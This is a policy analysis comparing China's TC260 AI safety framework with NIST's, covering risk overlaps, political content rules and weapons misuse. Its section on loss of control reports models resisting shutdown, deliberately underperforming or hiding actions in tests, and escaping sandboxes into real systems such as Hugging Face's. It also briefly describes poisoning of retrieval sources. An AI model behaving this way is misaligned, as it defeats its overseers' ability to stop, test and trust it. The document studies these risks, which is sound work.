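Seven rows match closely and five match partially. The rows on weapons, false information and intellectual property use TC260's wording from 2024, so they show that the committee has named these risks but not how version 3.0 treats them.

Most of the close matches concern faults in a system or attacks on it, while most of the partial matches concern the content of a model's output. NIST describes abusive content by the harm it does, and its main examples are sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent. TC260's general term, "illegal information", covers this material because Chinese law bans pornography, but it also covers anything else the law forbids, which could include a political cartoon that NIST would not classify as abusive.

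The row on human-AI configuration, NIST's term for the ways people and AI systems work badly together, is partial for another reason. NIST includes trusting a system too much or too little and becoming emotionally attached to it. TC260 is also concerned about attachment. In version 1.0, it addressed excessive trust by advising users to avoid "complete reliance on AI" and to record when they overruled the AI. This advice is sensible, but it treats over-reliance more as something users must avoid than as a risk of the product.

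Some of the overlap could disappear if NIST extended the deletions that the White House ordered in the AI RMF to the Generative AI Profile. This could weaken the rows on information integrity, bias and the environment, which all have at least a partial match in TC260's framework.

### What 44 policy documents showed

A crosswalk of two frameworks depends heavily on the judgement of whoever draws it up. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison of 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, which the researchers collected in April 2024 and read in their original languages. The government documents came from a digital policy database and a report by the consultancy Concordia AI. The researchers added company white papers and the reports that developers publish with their models. They left out think-tank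 reports, local policies and international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

The researchers read the text line by line and tagged 430 passages by type of risk and type of governance, using categories adapted from CSET's archive of AI policy. Two authors then independently graded the overlap in each category and discussed their disagreements until they agreed on a grade. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant that there were also important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

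| Overlap | Risks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability |
| Moderate | Weak robustness; bias and discrimination; poor explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Privacy |

Siddiqui and colleagues found that China's industry ministry and a related think tank used the idea of reliability in much the same way as NIST, which defines a reliable system as one that performs as required without failing. The tone differed on explainability. American documents were more optimistic about methods for explaining what models do, while Chinese documents more often treated opacity as a problem built into the algorithms, as TC260's version 3.0 still does.

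The weak grade for privacy seems to contradict the close match in the crosswalk. The paper discusses only the strong and moderate categories at length, so it does not fully explain the difference, though it mentions that American documents put more emphasis on technologies that protect privacy. A crosswalk shows only whether both governments list a risk such as data leaks, and they can list the same risk but give it very different amounts of attention.

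The study has some weaknesses. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages but only 22 of the American ones, so the study often compares a Chinese company with an American official. Siddiqui and colleagues also did not calculate how often their graders agreed before discussing a case, so it is hard to tell how reliably the graders distinguished "strong" from "moderate". The researchers were also looking for subjects the two countries might usefully discuss, which gave them a reason to look for common ground.

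The researchers gathered their documents before TC260 had published any version of its framework, so the study cannot show how closely version 3.0 resembles NIST's work. But it does show that there was considerable agreement on technical risks before TC260 wrote the framework.

### Hallucination, bias and poisoned data

Three of the close matches repay a closer look.

In 2024 TC260 described hallucination as untruthful or unreasonable content that a model presents "as if it were a fact". NIST calls it confabulation, partly because some people object that "hallucination" makes software sound human. NIST's definition also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts what the model wrote earlier.

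In version 3.0, TC260 expanded its definition to include output that departs from the given context, which brought it closer to NIST's. Both bodies would recognise the fault if the triage chatbot cited a guideline that nobody wrote. They also explain it in the same way. TC260 writes that a model fits limited data to a complex world and that statistical judgements cannot be absolutely reliable. NIST traces confabulation to models that predict likely text from patterns in their training data.

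The remaining difference is that NIST's definition stresses that the model states the falsehood confidently and may mislead people, while TC260's item in version 3.0 focuses on the mismatch with reality. A chatbot that made something up but added "I may be wrong about this" would therefore fit TC260's description better than NIST's.

*Algorithmic bias.* TC260 identifies two causes. Developers may build in their own preferences, intentionally or not, when they choose and weight features, or the training data may be poor or insufficiently varied. NIST divides bias into systemic, statistical and human kinds, and stresses that all three can occur without any intention to discriminate. Systemic bias comes from the habits of institutions and societies. Its nearest TC260 equivalent is an item on "structural social discrimination" in the first version.

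TC260 told developers in 2024 to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the two countries share several of these categories, including ethnicity, sex and religion. They also found that the Chinese company Baichuan had acknowledged its models might not fully account for biases relevant outside China.

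A Chinese hospital might therefore check whether its chatbot takes rural patients from poorer provinces less seriously, while an American hospital might check whether its chatbot underestimates the pain of black patients. Both would be managing the same risk, but neither would learn much from the other's certificate. The Chinese and Western frameworks agree on what the risk is and what causes it, but only partly on which people a test should protect.

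NIST uses "data poisoning" to mean tampering with training data in order to manipulate a model. In version 3.0, TC260 also applies the term to attacks that alter a knowledge base, a document library, a web page or an agent's memory after the model is in use.

Suppose an intruder edits the hospital guidelines that the triage chatbot consults before answering, changing the temperature at which a baby's fever counts as an emergency. The chatbot's next answer could be dangerous even though the model itself has not changed. Both frameworks cover this risk, but TC260 calls it poisoning, while NIST's profile would put it under information security. If the intruder had planted hidden instructions instead of a false number, NIST would call it indirect prompt injection.

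Both sides recognise contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components as dangers. In a state television report that 央广网 republished in September 2026, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China still lacked regular professional testing for them. His admission is useful because his centre helped to draft version 3.0.

### Would any two long lists overlap?

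An obvious objection is that matches like these are almost inevitable, since any long enough list of ways AI can go wrong will include bias, hackers and bad data. To judge whether the overlap means anything, we need some idea of what a lack of overlap would have looked like.

For comparison, an ordinary bank's list of operational risks, written without considering AI, would probably include leaks of customers' data, cyberattacks, unreliable suppliers, discrimination in lending and environmental damage. Those risks would match five of NIST's twelve rows, and all five are among the seven close matches with TC260. So the objection is largely right about the row headings. A shared concern with information security is little evidence of convergence, because most large organizations have it too.

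Some of the risks that both sides list would not appear on a bank's list. TC260's version 3.0 says that synthetic data can make a model lose rare cases and drift from the real distribution. NIST's profile describes the same process, known as model collapse, in its row on bias and homogenization. Both also include personal data hidden in a model's parameters and output that strays from its context. These matches are specific enough to suggest that the two sides are describing the same technology and reading much of the same research.

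TC260's version 1.0 also had gaps. Its 26 risks did not include AI's energy use or environmental effects, so it would have scored "no match" on the row NIST had published on the subject two months earlier. It also had no item on emotional attachment to AI. According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 added energy use and mentioned emotional dependence.

The risk list in TC260's other text, the standard for generative AI services, covers only what an answer might contain, so it leaves out risks such as a data centre's electricity use or a backdoor in a software library. If TC260 had built its framework around that list, several of NIST's rows would have had no match. TC260 could therefore have produced a framework with little in common with NIST's, using mostly material it already had.

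The gaps closed mainly because TC260 added to its list. Some of this was deliberate, according to Hong, an expert quoted in China Daily, who said version 2.0 of the framework brought China further into line with international norms and took up shared ideas such as trustworthy AI. Some of it would probably have happened anyway, since AI's electricity use was widely known by 2025.

### From naming a risk to managing it

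Agreement on risks is of limited practical use if each side expects companies to handle them differently. TC260's main approach is to pair each risk with countermeasures. Version 1.0 ends with a table that lists one or more technical countermeasures for each of its 26 risks, and broader measures such as research, regulation or training for groups of risks. Version 3.0 still sorts its countermeasures into the same three classes as its risks.

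TC260's 2024 table matches countermeasures to risks imprecisely. It lists the same countermeasure, following secure development standards, for five of the six risks from models and algorithms, including bias, theft and hallucination. For the use of AI in cyberattacks, it lists a mechanism to stop people from tampering with the model, which helps protect the model itself but does little to stop hackers from using it to attack others.

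Data poisoning shares an entry with improper training data, and the entry lists five countermeasures. They include respecting intellectual property and complying with export controls, which would not stop someone from poisoning data. The useful countermeasure against poisoning is filtering out wrong data, but it works only if the poisoned data looks wrong.

Sheehan and Singer were pleased that TC260 acknowledged the risks of open-source models in Version 2.0, but they found its response unsatisfying because it amounted to stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another.

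Unlike TC260, which groups its measures by risk, NIST's Generative AI Profile arranges more than 200 suggested actions under the AI RMF's four functions and tags each with the risks it addresses. For confabulation, one action is to check the sources and citations in a model's output before release and during use. This check would have caught the guideline the triage chatbot made up. A company could easily use a spreadsheet to rearrange NIST's actions by risk, or TC260's measures by management task. The result would be uneven, since NIST's actions tend to be more specific than the measures in TC260's first version, but the company could keep both in one set of records.

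The two sides also divide the work in similar ways. In version 1.0, TC260 gave developers ten duties, service providers ten, users in important sectors nine and the general public six. In version 3.0, it arranges its guidelines in four stages, from development to use. NIST's life cycle has more stages, with separate ones for planning, collecting data, and building, checking, deploying and monitoring the model. Most of the extra stages fall within what TC260 calls development.

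The 2024 version assigns responsibilities more concretely in the hospital's case. The model's developer should test it and report its weaknesses. The company selling the chatbot should make sure staff understand how accurate it is. Because the hospital uses the system in a field that affects people's health, it should audit the system regularly and be able to switch quickly to human triage after an accident. NIST would have the hospital address much the same issues, but lets it decide who is responsible for each.

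The two frameworks differ more on the public's role. TC260 mainly instructed the public, advising ordinary users to choose reputable providers, read the terms of service and protect children from excessive use. It also told developers to listen to public opinion and called for a way to handle complaints. NIST gives more attention to people affected by a system they never chose to use, such as patients whom the chatbot sorts, and mainly recommends asking for their views.

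The two sides differ in how they check AI systems. NIST recommends that the people who test a model should not be the ones who built it, and an organisation can satisfy this with two separate teams. Siddiqui and colleagues found in 2024 that American documents favoured outside audits, while Chinese ones tended to treat them as an option for companies that lacked the staff to do their own. They also graded the overlap on risk assessment as weak, which suggests that a shared list of risks does not imply a shared process.

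The Chinese position has since moved towards outside checks. In the television report that 央广网 republished, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which also helped draft version 3.0, described a three-layer system: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and carry out spot checks. American auditors would be familiar with the second layer, but NIST has no equivalent of the third because it has no inspectors.

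A company that sells medical chatbots in both countries could therefore keep one list of risks and one record of who deals with each, but it would have to write that record for two readers. In Seattle, the reader might be the company's own board, which can accept a risk it considers worth taking. In Hangzhou, the reader might be an official checking whether the company did what it wrote down.

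## Political content and other risks that only one side lists

Chinese officials also check for risks that companies following Western frameworks have no reason to record. Most of these risks are political, and TC260 lists them first.

### The 31 risks

Appendix A of TC260's generative AI standard sorts its 31 risks into five groups.

| Group | Risks | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| A.1 | 8 | Content contrary to "socialist core values" |
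| A.2 | 9 | Discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health, and any other kind |
| A.3 | 5 | Commercial violations, such as breaching copyright or leaking trade secrets |
| A.4 | 7 | Harm to other people's health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information or other rights |
| A.5 | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers from sensitive services, such as medical ones |

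TC260 labels the appendix "for reference", but the main text requires a minimum share of answers to be free of all 31 risks.

The first four groups, A.1 to A.4, also restrict training data. Before collecting data from a source such as a website, a provider must sample its content. If more than 5% of the content falls under these groups, the provider must exclude the whole source. A foreign newspaper that often criticises the Party could fail this check, and its sports coverage would then be excluded too.

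A.1 gets the most attention in testing. Under the recommended assessment method, each risk in A.1 should have at least twice as many filter keywords as each kind of discrimination, while the other three groups have no minimum.

### What group A.1 contains

Many countries would recognise some of the eight items in A.1, while others make sense only under one-party rule.

| Item in A.1 | How familiar it is elsewhere |
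|---|---|
| Inciting people to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system | Many countries ban calls for violent revolt, but few protect a particular political system from argument |
| Endangering national security and interests, and harming the national image | Security is familiar, but image is not |
| Inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability | Partly familiar, though Britain let Scotland vote on independence in 2014 |
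| Promoting terrorism or extremism | Familiar, though governments disagree about who is an extremist |
| Promoting ethnic hatred | Familiar, and close to NIST's "hateful content" |
| Promoting violence, obscenity or pornography | Familiar, though many countries allow pornography for adults |
| Spreading false and harmful information | Familiar as a worry, but less so as something for officials to forbid |
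| Other content that laws and regulations prohibit | Any country could write this, and each would mean its own laws |

TC260 often combines a familiar concern with an unfamiliar one in a single item. For example, the second item in A.1 could cover both a chatbot that reveals where a country keeps its missiles and one that says the country's trains are filthy. A foreign regulator therefore couldn't separate the two kinds of concern just by deleting items from A.1, and would have to rewrite several of them.

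The first item would conflict with American law even if it were rewritten, because that law protects a call for revolution unless the speaker intends to provoke immediate lawless action and is likely to succeed.

### Questions to refuse and questions to answer

A provider could easily pass a test for forbidden content by training its chatbot to refuse anything that sounds political. TC260 prevents this with two banks of test questions, one that the chatbot must refuse and one that it must answer. The first covers at least the 17 risks in A.1 and A.2. The second covers China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, as well as everyday subjects such as geography, customs, gender and occupation.

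Many of the same subjects appear in both banks, but the questions differ. For example, "Why are women worse at their jobs?" might belong in the bank of questions a model should refuse, and "How many Chinese doctors are women?" in the bank of questions it should answer.

TC260 does not explain why the chatbot must answer questions about China's system and history. One plausible reason is that a crude keyword filter would block these subjects, and a chatbot that refused any question containing the word "martyr" would be no use to a child doing history homework.

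The other reason is political. If a chatbot refuses to discuss the Party's history, the user may look for an answer elsewhere, whereas an answer can give the official account. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) supports this reading because it included an instruction for providers to guide the model towards "positive" content. The final standard's requirements for model output omit that instruction, but the standard keeps the questions that a chatbot must answer.

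Chinese developers could already test a model's political knowledge. The China Media Project (2025) found that two popular Chinese tests, C-Eval and CMMLU, reflect a consensus about what a model needs to know to discuss China's political system correctly. University researchers, not regulators, seem to have written the tests. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and several others reported scores in the 80s or 90s.

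A model can answer a question while telling the user very little. In June 2025 the China Media Project (2025) compared two versions of DeepSeek's R1 model. The original explored a sensitive question at length, while the later version, R1-0528, tended to give a few evasive points that read like statements from Party representatives. The share of sensitive questions in Chinese that received complete answers had already fallen from 52% with DeepSeek's V3 model to 30% with the original R1. Evasive replies like these are not refusals, so they could probably satisfy the second bank.

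The standard makes an exception for specialised models. The provider of a hospital triage chatbot, for example, can leave irrelevant subjects such as heroic martyrs out of the questions the chatbot must answer, but then has to add them to the questions it must refuse. A general chatbot could therefore comply by answering a question about a revolutionary hero, while the hospital's chatbot could comply by refusing the same question.

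### Rights against the state

TC260 does protect individuals by requiring providers to get a person's consent before training on their personal information, and separate consent if the information is sensitive. Users must also be able to stop a provider from training on what they type, for example through a setting within four clicks of the main screen. These requirements are firmer than NIST's guidance, which is voluntary.

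But they protect people from companies and from one another. The 31 risks don't include harm by the state, such as a ministry using a chatbot's records to find dissidents. Some of the standard's safety measures would make such records easier to compile. Providers must detect users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy text and warn them that doing so can lead to suspension. A model that runs on a phone must keep safety logs that it can upload or export.

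In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 also promises to act on risks to the public's "lawful rights and interests", along with risks to the public interest, national security and human survival. The word "lawful" limits these rights and interests to those the law grants. For example, if the law lets the police read a conversation, the speaker has no lawful interest in keeping it from them.

NIST's AI RMF counts threats to civil liberties among the harms of AI, and governments can cause that harm as easily as companies can. But the framework gives nobody a legal claim against a police force that ignores it. The two sides differ in what they are willing to call a risk, which is weak evidence of how well either government behaves.

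The American government also makes political demands. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) has a section headed "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values". These two aims will conflict whenever someone uses free speech to attack American values. One of the executive orders that accompanied the plan, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets out the administration's definition of "unbiased AI", according to the news site FedScoop. It also tells the government's budget office to ensure that agencies use models that fit the definition.

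The American test is also a rule about political content, and Americans who object to A.1 should acknowledge that. But its reach is much narrower. A company that fails it loses federal customers but can still sell to everyone else, while a Chinese provider that fails its filing cannot offer its chatbot to the public.

### Three subjects NIST has to remove

The plan also orders NIST to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. TC260's texts cover something close to all three, so if NIST carries out the order broadly, these could become risks that only the Chinese side lists.

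NIST could also carry out the order narrowly. It doesn't mention discrimination, so NIST could delete the phrase "diversity, equity and inclusion" and still tell companies to look for harmful bias. NIST could keep its warnings about electricity use without mentioning the climate. Misinformation is harder to describe in other words, and the two governments do disagree about it. The White House treats official concern about misinformation as a threat to free speech, whereas TC260 makes false and harmful information a reason to fail an answer. A.1 is a fair example of what worries the White House, because a government with the power to forbid false statements can also decide what counts as false.

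### Export controls as a safety risk

Version 3.0 lists supply chain disruption as an inherent risk, alongside hallucination and poor data. TC260 writes that "certain countries" use technology monopolies and export controls as coercive measures and maliciously block the global AI supply chain. It sees a prominent risk that supplies of chips, software, tools and services will be cut off as a result.

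The "certain countries" plainly include the United States, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China. The risk TC260 describes is an intended effect of those restrictions. NIST could hardly add it to its own framework, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which administers the restrictions.

The practical part of the clause is less controversial. Any company that depends on one foreign supplier should plan for a cutoff. The generative AI standard addresses this risk without assigning blame. It requires providers to have backups and recovery plans for their data, models, frameworks and tools. A French or Indian company that relies on American chips could adopt that requirement unchanged.

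American officials worry about dependence too. When NIST published its tests of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

### How often Chinese models repeat the official line

Those tests also measured political content. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates advanced models, compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic by asking them 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

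NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American ones. The rates were still fairly low. DeepSeek's V3.1 matched a misleading Party talking point in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to Ticong (2025), *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI ran the models on its own machines, so the pattern came from the models and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

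In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a larger set of questions. This time the score was the average share of Party talking points that a model agreed with in an answer. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. These scores cannot be compared with the ones from September because CAISI had changed the questions.

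The gap between languages is the most useful result, because testing Kimi in only one language would have been misleading. In English it appeared nearly free of official narratives, but in Chinese it appeared level with R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested.

This also counts against a claim by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, that alignment with the Party is "deepening with every new model". Kimi came out more than five months after R1-0528 and was no more censored in Chinese and less censored in English. The trend may have changed since then, but CAISI's three later reports do not show whether it has, because none of them includes a test of political content. Its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, published in May 2026, covers only capability and cost. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers security and safeguards, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary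 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking.

CAISI isn't impartial, given that Lutnick used the same announcement to declare that "American AI dominates". But its results fit the China Media Project's independent findings and are roughly what one would expect from TC260's standard. The two governments score the same behaviour in opposite directions. Repeating Beijing's position on Taiwan would probably help a model in its provider's Chinese filing and hurt it in CAISI's test.

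### Can the political items come out?

A sceptic could conclude from all this that TC260's standard is of no use outside China. The argument goes like this:

1. Providers that follow the standard must keep A.1 content out of their training data and answers.
2. Parts of A.1 protect one-party rule, which a democracy cannot ask its companies to do.
3. The items in A.1 affect the whole standard, from collecting data to testing the finished service.
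4. So no democracy can use the standard without also accepting its politics.

Providers must keep A.1 content out, which a democracy could not require of them. The argument therefore depends on whether the political items affect the rest of the standard. CSET's note on the 2023 draft separated widely recognised risks, such as bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, from guidelines specific to the "tightly censored Chinese internet", but that only distinguishes between kinds of risk. A better test is to remove A.1 and see whether the remaining requirements still work.

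Without A.1, 23 of the 31 risks remain. The standard has 22 numbered subsections of requirements, and only six refer to the risks in Appendix A or to "illegal and unhealthy information", the standard's general term for content in A.1 to A.4. Those six would still work with a shorter list. Providers would still sample websites, filter data and check answers, but would look for discrimination, stolen secrets and invasions of privacy instead of subversion.

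Most of the other sixteen would not change at all. Providers would still have to:

- keep records of where their training data came from, and respect its licences;
- have different people label data and review the labels;
- audit their code and look for backdoors in their models;
- keep the systems that train a model apart from those that run it;
- tell users about the service's limitations, and handle their complaints;
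- let guardians limit how long children use the service.

A regulator in Canada or Kenya could ask for all of this without mentioning socialism.

Deleting A.1 would also remove terrorism, ethnic hatred and the promotion of violence, so the regulator would have to restore those. It would also need its own list of questions that a chatbot must answer. A French list might include questions about the Algerian war.

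Removing A.1 would still leave some political content in the standard, including two passages that a careful regulator would rewrite. One calls for answers that fit "mainstream perception" as well as scientific knowledge, and in a country with a controlled press, the government partly shapes what is mainstream. The other says monitoring staff must keep up with national policies.

A foreign regulator can now change most of what TC260's standard forbids by editing its two-page appendix. The 2023 draft defined illegal and unhealthy information by pointing to 20 categories in a separate Chinese regulation on online content. It also banned training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. The final standard refers to its own appendix instead, and its rules on data sources no longer include the ban.

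The sceptic is wrong about the text, but the same flexibility is also worrying, because the keyword filters, suspensions and logs would work equally well with any list of forbidden subjects. A government that wanted to censor its citizens could replace A.1 with its own list and have most of the tools it needed.

The sceptic has a stronger argument about the models. A regulator can delete a page from a standard, but a company that buys a finished Chinese model cannot delete what the model learned under A.1. In tests for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the official guidance embedded in them. A hospital in Stockholm might not care, since its patients seldom ask about Taiwan, but a school or a newspaper would have more reason to.

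Buying an American model reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in *Nature* that found several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. No Chinese regulator had asked for this. The phrases were already on the internet, where the companies collected their training data.

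## Loss of human control and weapons risks

TC260 also lists loss of human control as a risk, while NIST does not. The reason here isn't political, since European officials and American AI companies worry about it too. They also share TC260's concern that AI could help someone build a weapon that kills thousands.

### Telling the two dangers apart

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Weapons misuse happens when a person uses an AI system to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In misuse, the harm comes from a user whose wishes the system follows, rather than from a system doing something that nobody in charge of it wants.

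A good way to tell weapons misuse from loss of control is to ask whether the people running the system can still stop it. If a terrorist asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus, the company that runs the chatbot can still cut the terrorist off. A hospital has lost control of its triage chatbot if staff shut it down and it carries on sorting patients, even if it sorts them well.

Open models are a harder case because a developer cannot recall the copies once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. But whoever runs a copy still controls it, so the danger is mostly misuse. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly separates misuse, in which threat actors do harm with the capabilities of a released or stolen model, from misalignment, in which agents can become difficult to control.

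The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters because they call for largely different remedies. To guard against misuse, a developer can remove dangerous knowledge from a model, train it to refuse certain requests and watch for suspicious customers. To guard against loss of control, it can limit what a system has permission to do, monitor it and make sure it can be switched off. Either risk can exist without the other. For example, a perfectly obedient model could still explain how to make nerve gas.

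Neither Chinese nor Western researchers have settled on a definition of loss of control. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term as applied to AI. It defines the ordinary Chinese word, *shikong* (失控), as something no longer working according to its rules or people's wishes, or people losing the ability to manage it. Apollo Research, a British group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found that existing definitions varied and proposed three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

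TC260 uses "loss of control" for different kinds of risk, so searching for the phrase can mislead. Version 2.0 of its framework warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to missiles and to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This is a misuse risk, because control is lost over the knowledge and the AI itself may be working normally. In version 1.0, "loss of control" also appears in an item on self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and similar uses, as one of several faults that careless use or an outside attack might cause.

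### From a distant possibility to reported behaviour

Version 1.0 listed uncontrollable AI last among its 26 risks and placed it "in the future". In the English text circulated by SESEC, TC260 described AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control from humans.

TC260's table of countermeasures listed only one technical measure for this risk, equipping AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive fields with efficient emergency controls. Those controls would help if the AI in a power station went wrong, but they would do little about an AI that had copied itself onto rented computers in another country.

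Version 2.0 sharpened the warning. According to Jiang, TC260 wrote that AI might make sudden "leaps" in intelligence "beyond expectation" before gathering resources and competing with humanity for control. TC260 also added a governing principle of trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance because the aim had expanded from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

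Sheehan and Singer report that the practical measures in version 2.0 included "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. TC260 presumably meant circuit breakers to stop an AI system automatically when it passes a set limit, as electrical ones do with current. One-click control leaves the decision to a person. Both fit the new appendix's principle that humans should keep final authority at critical stages, but they work only if the AI does not interfere with them.

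A year later, TC260 acknowledged that some models had not done so. Version 3.0 has a boxed passage on "unexpected autonomous behaviour", in which TC260 cites industry reports of three kinds:

- models that kept working after a user told them to stop, by interfering with the means of shutting them down;
- models that recognised a test and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result;
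- models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour raises new problems for controlling AI, interrupting it and trusting the results of safety tests. Unreliable test results affect every other part of the framework that relies on testing. If a model hides its abilities during a test, a regulator may certify it based on misleading results.

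These examples also changed how TC260 classifies loss of control. The committee still mentions AI escaping human control among the derivative risks, but it now lists "behaviour departing from expectations" as an inherent risk of the model, next to hallucination.

| Version | How TC260 describes the danger | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | A future risk, listed under ethics | Emergency controls in sensitive fields |
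| 2.0 (2025) | A future risk that could follow a sudden leap in intelligence | A governing principle; final human authority; circuit breakers and one-click control |
| 3.0 (2026) | Reported behaviour of existing models, and a possible future escape from human control | The same principle, with laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 warns more broadly that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. Recursive improvement means that each better model helps to build a still better one. TC260 asks whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what humans can foresee and control, and calls for attention and vigilance.

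Version 3.0 retains the principle from version 2.0 and applies it first to agents whose behaviour gets out of control. Another new passage calls for research into "consensus guidelines" for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. Neither passage specifies a capability level at which a developer must stop.

Both earlier versions listed self-awareness among the steps towards losing control. This has aged badly, because it invites readers to imagine a machine becoming conscious and resenting its owners, and none of the three reported behaviours requires either. A model that has learned to finish its tasks may treat a shutdown as an obstacle whether or not it is conscious.

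### What TC260 says about weapons

TC260 began with a fuller account of weapons risks. Version 1.0 warned that AI could greatly reduce the expertise "non-experts" need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The same item covered cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit software flaws.

TC260's list differs slightly from the Western one. NIST and the European Union include radiological weapons, such as a conventional bomb packed with radioactive waste, while TC260 names missiles instead. A missile can carry a weapon of mass destruction but is not one itself, so the Chinese list seems to follow the logic of export controls, which cover both.

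According to Version 2.0, models may learn the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from the broad collections of text they are trained on. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents before answering. Extremists could use the model's training and the retrieved documents together to learn about these weapons and even to make and use them, which TC260 thought would undermine existing arms control regimes.

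Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the most detailed acknowledgment by the Chinese government that training a modern AI inevitably takes in knowledge with military uses. They also cite the countermeasure of excluding sensitive weapons data from training, which was already among version 1.0's instructions to developers. Version 2.0 added a reason to doubt that exclusion would be enough. A model trained without a paper on nerve agents can still summarise one it finds through a search.

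To reduce weapons risks, Version 1.0 also recommended that providers cut features that people might abuse and improve their ability to trace what customers ultimately use a system for. Tracing works reasonably well for a chatbot on the provider's own servers, but very poorly for an open model that anyone can download. Most leading Chinese developers release their models openly.

In version 3.0, TC260 puts cyberattacks in their own group, which includes both misuse and loss of control. One item covers people who use AI to build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. Another covers agents that start with a legitimate task, then overstep the rules and attack a computer system on their own initiative. TC260 says the result could be a large security incident without any warning.

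Chinese and Western security scholars also discuss the misuse of AI with each other. In February 2026, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy held talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. The next month it published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), six essays on the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs. One essay is about disagreements over how to see the risk, and another is about whether China and the United States can contain it.

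### Which incidents did TC260 have in mind?

TC260 names no laboratory in its passage on unexpected behaviour. But the example of models entering real outside systems closely resembles an incident two months before version 3.0 came out. In July 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke out of its evaluation environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, as the columnist Thorbecke (2026) recounts in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

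The main elements match: a test, an escape from isolation and a break-in at a real organisation. TC260 attributes its examples to reports from the industry, and the break-in had been widely reported. TC260 was therefore very likely thinking of this incident, possibly along with similar ones from that summer. This is an inference, because the text gives no date or company.

The other candidate is a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which bypassed a sandbox (a sealed environment for testing software) in August 2026. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says the sandbox belonged to Britain's AI Security Institute, while Thorbecke attributes the finding to Frontier Security, an American company. Neither account reports that Kimi broke into anyone else's systems, so it fits TC260's description less well than the OpenAI agent does.

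Western researchers had been reporting the other two behaviours for longer. Since at least 2025, they had described models that resist shutdown or deliberately underperform in tests. All three of TC260's examples could therefore come from Western work, which is some evidence that the two sides now draw on the same findings as well as the same vocabulary.

The Hugging Face incident also shows how entangled the two countries' models have become. An American agent caused the break-in, and Hugging Face analysed it using GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because American models with tighter restrictions had proved less useful.

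### The gap in NIST and ISO, and the European text that fills it

NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, lists CBRN information or capabilities as one of its twelve risks. It described the risk at the time as less serious than TC260 did. It cited research in which language models gave would-be attackers little help beyond an ordinary search engine, and pointed out that making a weapon still takes skill, materials and equipment. Models have become far more capable since then, but TC260 offered no evidence when it claimed in September 2024 that AI could "greatly" reduce the expertise needed.

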